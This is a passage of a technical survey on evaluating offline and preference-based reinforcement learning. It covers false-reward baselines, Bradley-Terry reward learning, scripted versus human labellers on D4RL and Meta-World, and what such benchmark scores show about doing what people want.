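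### False-reward baselines since 2023

Li and colleagues propose that researchers train each offline algorithm on false rewards as well as true ones and report both scores. This requires three extra sets of training runs per dataset, which is little computation by the standards of the field. The difference between the scores shows how much the true rewards added on that dataset. It does not measure how well the algorithm could use rewards elsewhere, because true rewards can add little on a dataset where an agent can score above 90 just by surviving.

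Some researchers who study learned rewards have responded by using different datasets. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces new datasets from Meta-World and the DM Control Suite because D4RL scores can be high even with wrong rewards. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reuse the Meta-World datasets and note that agents cannot learn from them when the rewards are random or constant. Their main results do not include scores for agents trained on false rewards.

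Choosing better data is an improvement, but the result of a check with one algorithm may not hold for another. Trained on the hopper medium-replay data with all rewards set to zero, conservative Q-learning scored 1.9 and ATAC scored 65.7. Kang and Oh's method uses adversarial training similar to ATAC's, so it would be worth testing directly with false rewards.

The false-reward baseline would be most informative for methods that replace D4RL's rewards with learned ones. *SR-Reward* (2025) compares agents trained on its learned rewards with agents trained on the true rewards and with behavior cloning. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) also uses agents trained on the true rewards as its standard. On the hopper medium dataset, ATAC trained with every reward set to zero beat both behavior cloning and ATAC trained on the true rewards. A learned reward could therefore do well in both comparisons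 on that dataset without containing any information about the task.

The false-reward baseline would also help in judging new offline algorithms. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) sums scores on the same nine datasets as the table above. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) includes extra results on the expert data, where a false reward often lowers the score only slightly, and on the random data, where at least the half-cheetah is a better test of whether the score depends on the reward. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) subtracts a penalty for unfamiliar states and actions from the agent's value estimates. This kind of penalty encourages the agent to stay within the data whatever the rewards are, so a false-reward run would help show how much of a gain comes from the penalty alone.

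*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) applies the test to language models that improve by reading their earlier attempts and rewards, without any change to their weights. On all three benchmarks, the models improved about as much with random rewards, or with no rewards shown, as with the true ones. Reversing the rewards, so that the best attempts received the lowest rewards, reduced performance only slightly on two sets of programming problems.

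## Preference benchmarks: does the agent do what people want?

False-reward tests show whether a score depends on the recorded reward, but they assume the true reward is the right one. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent is given no reward function and learns one from judgements about which of two recordings shows better behaviour. This suits aims such as a natural-looking walk, which people can recognise more easily than define. In most preference benchmarks, however, a program makes the judgements using a reward function hidden from the agent. A high score then shows that the agent recovered that function, which may or may not describe what people want.

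### From comparisons to a reward function

A labeller compares two short clips of recorded behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one or calls them equal. A neural network predicts a reward for every step, and R(A) is the sum of its predictions over clip A. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, turns the two sums into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

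If the network gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 2, the probability that the labeller prefers A is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) = 73%. With totals of 5 and 2, it would be 95%.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labeller's choice. If clip A's total is 3 and clip B's is 2, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training pushes A's total down and B's up. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, so its loss is lowest when the totals are equal.

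The trained network then assigns a reward to every transition in the dataset, and an offline algorithm, usually IQL, learns a policy from those rewards. The agent collects no new experience during training, and the labeller only has to watch existing recordings.

Comparisons between equally long clips do not determine the reward's absolute level. Adding 5 to the reward of every step raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. A network whose rewards are all positive can therefore fit the labels as well as one whose rewards are all negative. The difference matters when episodes can end early, as with the constant rewards on the hopper's data.

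### Scripted labellers and their mistakes

A program called a scripted labeller usually stands in for a person. It adds up the true rewards in each clip and marks the clip with the higher total as preferred. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Choi, Jung and colleagues use 25-step clips from Meta-World, where each step earns a reward between 0 and 10. Their labeller marks two clips as equal if their totals differ by less than 12.5, so 120 and 130 count as a tie, but 140 is preferred to 120.

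After training, the benchmark scores the policy by the same hidden reward, or by success at the reward's intended task. The test therefore doesn't detect faults in the reward. The football agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball would still get full marks, because the scripted labeller would also prefer clips with more touches.

Lee, Smith and colleagues built B-Pref in 2021 to make scripted labellers less perfect. It tests agents that practise while they learn, and its labellers can go wrong in several ways:

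- They choose at random to some degree, with more errors when two clips are close.
- They reverse a fixed share of their answers.
- They give more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning.
- They skip comparisons between two poor clips.
- They call clips equal when the totals are similar.

Random errors are a mild test because a large enough set of labels averages them out. If a labeller reverses 30% of its answers at random, it still prefers the better clip 70% of the time. Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of their labels, and on a lever-pulling task their method still did better than a simpler one given only correct labels.

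The labeller that overweights the end of a clip is more worrying, because collecting more of its labels only teaches the bias more accurately. But even this labeller's preferences are a distorted version of the benchmark's reward, and none of B-Pref's labellers represents a person who wants something the reward leaves out.

### Datasets on which false rewards fail

Agents can score well on D4RL even when trained on false rewards, so Choi and colleagues collected new data for testing preference methods. They trained soft actor-critic agents on eight Meta-World tasks, stopped at a success rate of roughly 50%, and kept all the data collected up to that point. IQL succeeded in 56% to 100% of attempts when trained on these datasets with the true rewards. When the rewards were negated or replaced with zeros or random numbers, its success rate never exceeded 26%.

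The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over six runs. The standard method is the procedure described above. Both preference methods used 500 comparisons from the scripted labeller.

| Task | True rewards | Zeros | Standard method | Choi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close a box | 93.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 51.5 |
| press a button from above | 88.3 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 67.2 |
| the same, past a wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 79.1 |
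| turn a dial | 75.4 | 16.1 | 50.2 | 79.1 |
| sweep a puck away | 98.3 | 0.2 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| sweep a puck into a hole | 78.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 49.1 |
| open a drawer | 100.0 | 25.7 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| pull a lever | 98.5 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 95.7 |
| average | 86.1 | 10.3 | 40.4 | 74.8 |

With 500 comparisons, the standard method had no real advantage over using a reward of zero everywhere on either button task or on sweeping into a hole.

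Choi and colleagues conclude that earlier methods rarely beat the standard one on these data, and the average scores mostly support this. A transformer-based reward network and a method that chooses its own comparisons improved on the standard method by at most about two points. Two methods that learn a policy without a separate reward network averaged only 15 and 24. The exception is SeqRank, which compares each new clip with the previous one and averaged 50.

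Their own method asks for comparisons in an order that produces a ranked list of clips. It places each new clip by binary search, comparing it first with a clip in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. Every clip in the finished list then counts as better than all those below it, which yielded about 11 labelled pairs per comparison in their experiments.

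The method also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula with the totals themselves:

P(A preferred to B) = R(A) / [R(A) + R(B)]

Totals of 3 and 2 now give 60% rather than 73%. To give 73%, the totals must be in the ratio 20.1 to 7.4, so the new formula spreads the rewards of good clips further apart. On the box task, success rose from 10.3% to 22.7% with the list alone, to 11.3% with the new formula alone, and to 51.5% with both.

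The standard method was also undertrained. When Choi and colleagues trained the reward networks for 5,000 passes through the labels instead of 300, its score rose from 10.3% to 31.8% on the box task and from 40% to 57% on average. Their own method kept a clear lead, with 76.6% on the box task, but much of the standard method's failure in the table comes from too few training passes rather than a lack of information in the labels.

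In the task with a button behind a wall, the learned reward produced a higher success rate than the true reward, 79.1% against 56.3%. Success is not the same as reward, and a learned reward that separates good and bad behaviour more sharply may be easier for IQL to learn from. The score therefore reflects both how well the learned reward recovers the true one and how well it suits the offline algorithm.

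On the control datasets, 500 comparisons were not always enough to match the results of training with the true reward. A simulated walker achieved a return of 822, close to the 840 it achieved with the true reward. A humanoid, whose body is much harder to control, achieved 104, compared with 251 with the true reward.

Choi and colleagues also tried human labels on a new dataset for the button task. With 200 comparisons, the standard method succeeded in 38% of attempts and theirs in 91%. One of the researchers supplied all the labels, so the experiment shows that the method can work with human labels, but not how well it would work with labels from people who have never seen the task.

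### Objectives that nobody recorded

A known reward is convenient for testing, but preference learning is meant to produce behaviour for which no reward exists. Shin and colleagues designed tasks that require such behaviour. In recordings from an open maze, a ball travels between random points and never circles the maze anticlockwise. A policy learned to make it do so after one of the researchers compared clips from the recordings. Other policies traced a Z or the shape of a digital 2. In a walled maze, 25 comparisons were enough to train a policy to detour around a forbidden area on its way to the goal.

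A cart-pole task, in which a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it, allows a numerical check. The dataset contains 1,000 episodes of random movement, each 200 steps long. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 200, that fit the requested behaviour.

| Requested behaviour | In the random recordings | After learning from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| balance the pole | 23 | 111 |
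| swing it round clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| swing it round anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

As in ExORL, one set of recordings serves many purposes, but here the objective is given through comparisons instead of a formula. The results are good evidence that a person can ask for something new. However, the policies are far from perfect, and the results on the two swinging tasks differ by 62 steps even though the tasks are mirror images.

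Shin and colleagues then recruited six people to teach an agent to reach a goal in the walled maze and to circle the open one. Each person answered 100 comparisons for the goal task. Policies trained on 15 labels from the pooled answers earned a return of 122.6 when the comparisons were those on which several reward networks disagreed most, and 122.5 when they were chosen at random. Policies trained on the true reward earned 134.6, and those trained on a reward of zero earned about 35. All six participants also managed to teach the circling behaviour.

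The six participants' labels clearly carried information about the task. But Shin and colleagues had told them which goal to teach, so they were doing the same job as a scripted labeller. The study shows that people can communicate an assigned objective, but it is harder to find out what they would have asked for themselves.

### Labels from a crowd

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected human labels on a larger scale. About 100 paid workers, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, compared clips from D4RL, Atari and a driving simulator. They received a description of each task, standards for judging it and five examples with explanations. Yuan and colleagues mixed in clips that experts had already judged and threw out labels when accuracy on those clips was too low. In a trial on a left-turn driving task, the examples and the filter raised agreement with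 the experts to 98%.

The table compares IQL policies trained on the written reward, on comparisons by a scripted labeller and on comparisons by the crowd. The D4RL rows give normalised scores for a simple reward network, and the last row gives success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | Written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL runners (9 datasets) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
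| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Adroit robot hand (9 datasets) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| driving (3 scenarios) | 70 | 63 | 71 |

Crowd and scripted labels appear to work equally well on the locomotion tasks, partly because scores on several of those datasets barely depend on the reward, and partly because the average hides large differences. On the hopper's medium-replay data, crowd labels gave 87.1 and scripted labels 70.1. When the reward network was a transformer, crowd labels gave 22.7 and scripted labels 64.4. The result of a single comparison between human and scripted labels can evidently depend as much on the reward network as on the labels.

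In five Atari games, policies trained on crowd labels scored at least as high as those trained on scripted labels, though in three of the games the difference was negligible or well within the spread between runs. The difference was clearest in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Policies trained on crowd labels scored 33.5 in that game, compared with 3.0 for scripted labels and 79.9 for the written reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that the score omits. For instance, a scripted labeller rates two clips equally if no brick breaks in either, but a person can see which player is about to miss the ball.

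A similar problem may affect the hopper. Two clips of equal length earn the same number of points for staying upright, so the scripted labeller compares them almost entirely by speed. A person would probably mark down a hopper that is lurching forwards and about to fall. The 2026 study discussed below found that even large numbers of scripted labels were ineffective on the hopper's medium-replay data, and used human labels there instead.

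The driving row is the most informative in the table because success means reaching the destination and does not depend on the written reward. That reward has eight parts, including penalties for collisions and lane changes, which the researchers adjusted repeatedly. Agents trained on crowd comparisons did as well on average as those trained on the written reward, succeeding more often on the left turn (70% against 53%) and less often on ordinary cruising (62% against 71%). Yuan and colleagues describe the crowd-trained driver as more cautious and law-abiding, in line with human intentions. Their measurements support this only slightly, since its average speed was 12.2 instead of 12.4 and its comfort was almost the same.

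They also ran one small test in which people judged the finished behaviour. Workers had compared clips of a simulated walker on five qualities, including how human it looked, and the policy trained on those comparisons could aim for more or less of each. Five evaluators watched three videos made with low, medium and high settings for human likeness, without knowing which was which. All five correctly identified the high setting, and four identified the low one. One set of videos is very limited evidence, but the test compares the agent's behaviour with people's opinion rather than a formula. The Meta Motivo study also had people rate humanoid motion, and they found the agent with the lower return more natural.

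### Human and scripted labels on the same datasets

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of judgements to about ten per task. The method encodes each clip with a network pretrained on videos of everyday human activity, matches unlabelled clips to similar labelled ones, and copies the preferences across, which produces thousands of extra labels.

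Their main results use a scripted labeller, but they repeated seven of the experiments with human labels. The D4RL labels came from an earlier study, and four people without a robotics background labelled the Meta-World clips. The next table also includes results for IQL trained on the true rewards and on all-zero rewards, which Luu and colleagues report separately. The first three rows show normalised scores, and the next four show success rates in per cent.

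| Dataset | True rewards | Zeros | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 104.5 | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 72.6 | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 109.9 | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Meta-World, open a door | 79.2 | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Meta-World, open a drawer | 83.2 | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Meta-World, slide a plate | 56.0 | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
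| Meta-World, sweep into a hole | 65.6 | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| average | 81.6 | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The last two Meta-World rows in the original table look suspiciously similar, with the same average for scripted labels and the same spreads between runs. The averages are probably right, because the paper's main results also list 57.6 for each task. But the main results list a spread of 7.4 for sweeping, not 5.4, so at least one spread looks like a copying error. The number of datasets also differs, with six in the text and seven in the table.

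Human labels lowered the average by about three points, and more than three-quarters of that loss came from the walker's medium-expert data. Without that dataset, human labels lowered the average from 73.7 to 72.9. On that dataset, the policy trained on human labels scored below one trained on zeros, but the order is uncertain because results vary between runs.

The drop from 108.1 to 90.8 has at least two possible explanations. The human labels may have been poor, or too few to be reliable. Yuan and colleagues' crowd labels gave 109.4 on the same dataset, so human judgement as such does not seem to be the problem. Alternatively, the labellers may have preferred a steadier or more natural walk to a faster one, and the policy may have learned to walk that way, but the benchmark would still have scored it on speed. An agent could therefore lose points for doing exactly what its labellers wanted,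 because even the "human" column measures agreement with the written reward.

The real-robot tests avoid this difficulty because anyone can see whether the robot succeeded. A person gave five judgements for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. Each method then had ten attempts at each task, which is a small sample. The method trained on these judgements lifted the banana eight times and opened the drawer seven times. The standard method succeeded five times at each task, and behavioural cloning lifted the banana twice and opened the drawer four times.

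### People who disagree with one another

Fitting a single reward function to many users' answers assumes that they share the same preferences. Suppose six of ten users prefer a fast walk to a slow one, and the other four prefer the slow walk. The Bradley-Terry model fits their pooled answers by giving the fast walk a total reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The size of this difference reflects the split in opinion, but a policy that maximises the reward always walks fast, just as it would if all ten users had agreed.

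Sometimes no reward can fit the majority's preferences, because they form a cycle. Suppose one user ranks three gaits A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The model's best fit gives all three gaits the same total reward, although no user is indifferent. Choi and colleagues assume that such cycles don't occur when they build their ranked lists. They acknowledge that real preferences may break this assumption, and suggest building a separate list for each aspect of the behaviour.

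The human studies mostly do not address what happens when people want different things. Pooling helped in Shin and colleagues' study because all six participants were teaching the same goal. Yuan and colleagues' filter treats departures from the experts' answers as mistakes, which is sensible when the task is to turn left without a collision. If the question were how cautiously a car should drive, the same filter would remove people with different but legitimate views, and 98% agreement would show only that the remaining labels matched the experts' preferences. Luu and colleagues report one score per dataset rather than per participant, so their 2026 results do not show whether the four participants wanted the same thing.

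A better test would collect enough labels from each person to train a separate policy for them, then measure how satisfied each person was with their own policy and with one trained on everyone's labels. It would report the lowest satisfaction scores as well as the average, because an average could hide a minority whom the shared policy serves badly.

### Rewards that track the wrong feature

A reward network can also fit every label but learn the wrong thing. If the preferred clips of a drawer opening happen to be the brightly lit ones, the network can fit the labels by rewarding brightness instead of an open drawer. CoinRun agents faced the same ambiguity between reaching the coin and reaching the wall.

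To test how much irrelevant features affect their method, Luu and colleagues changed the lighting, surface textures and background of the unlabelled clips. Average success on the door and drawer tasks was 77.6% without changes and between 73.6% and 81.6% with them. The video network can evidently match clips of the same behaviour in different surroundings.

This result is limited because the reward network and the policy in these simulated tasks read the exact positions of objects, not images. The changed scenery could therefore affect only the copying of labels. The changes were also unrelated to the quality of the behaviour. A harder test would use a feature that accompanies good behaviour in the labelled clips but stops doing so later. For example, a tester could light the successful clips brightly and the failures dimly during labelling, then reverse the lighting and see which clips the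 network rewards.

A reward learned from very few labels can be wrong even without such a trap. On the real robot, the standard method's reward network, trained on five judgements, gave high rewards to part of a failed attempt to lift the banana. Held-out comparisons can catch such errors if they include the kinds of failure the agent will produce, but comparisons drawn at random from the recordings may contain few of these.

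### What the scores say about alignment

Researchers have good reasons to use scripted labellers, which cost almost nothing, treat every method the same, and can judge any pair. Methods that choose their own comparisons, such as Choi and colleagues', need this flexibility because a stored set of human labels covers only the pairs that someone has already judged. Because the true reward is known, researchers can also find out whether a failure came from the labels, the reward network or the offline algorithm. Choi and colleagues could not have tested so many methods, noise levels and label budgets with human volunteers.

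These advantages all depend on the assumption that the objective is known, which learning from people is supposed to remove. Yuan and colleagues argue that scripted labels may mislead, citing a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues that found frequent disagreement between scripted and human labels. Scripted scores are still useful as a minimum requirement, though meeting it doesn't guarantee that a method can learn from people. A method that can't recover a simple reward from 500 correct answers is unlikely to learn a subtler one from a person.

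How strong a claim a preference benchmark supports depends on who gives the labels and who judges the result.

| Labels come from | The policy is judged by | A high score supports the claim that |
|---|---|---|
| a program that reads the true reward | the same reward, or success at its task | the method can recover a known objective from comparisons |
| people with an assigned objective | a written reward or a success rate | people can convey that objective to the agent |
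| people who decide for themselves what is better | those people, without knowing which policy is which | the agent does what those people want |

Nearly all the results above belong in the first two rows. The walker's medium-expert data would be a good place to try the third. The labelers could watch the policies that scored 90.8 and 108.1 side by side, in random order, and choose the one they prefer. If they chose the lower-scoring policy, the 17-point gap would be a fault in the benchmark's reward, not in the agent.
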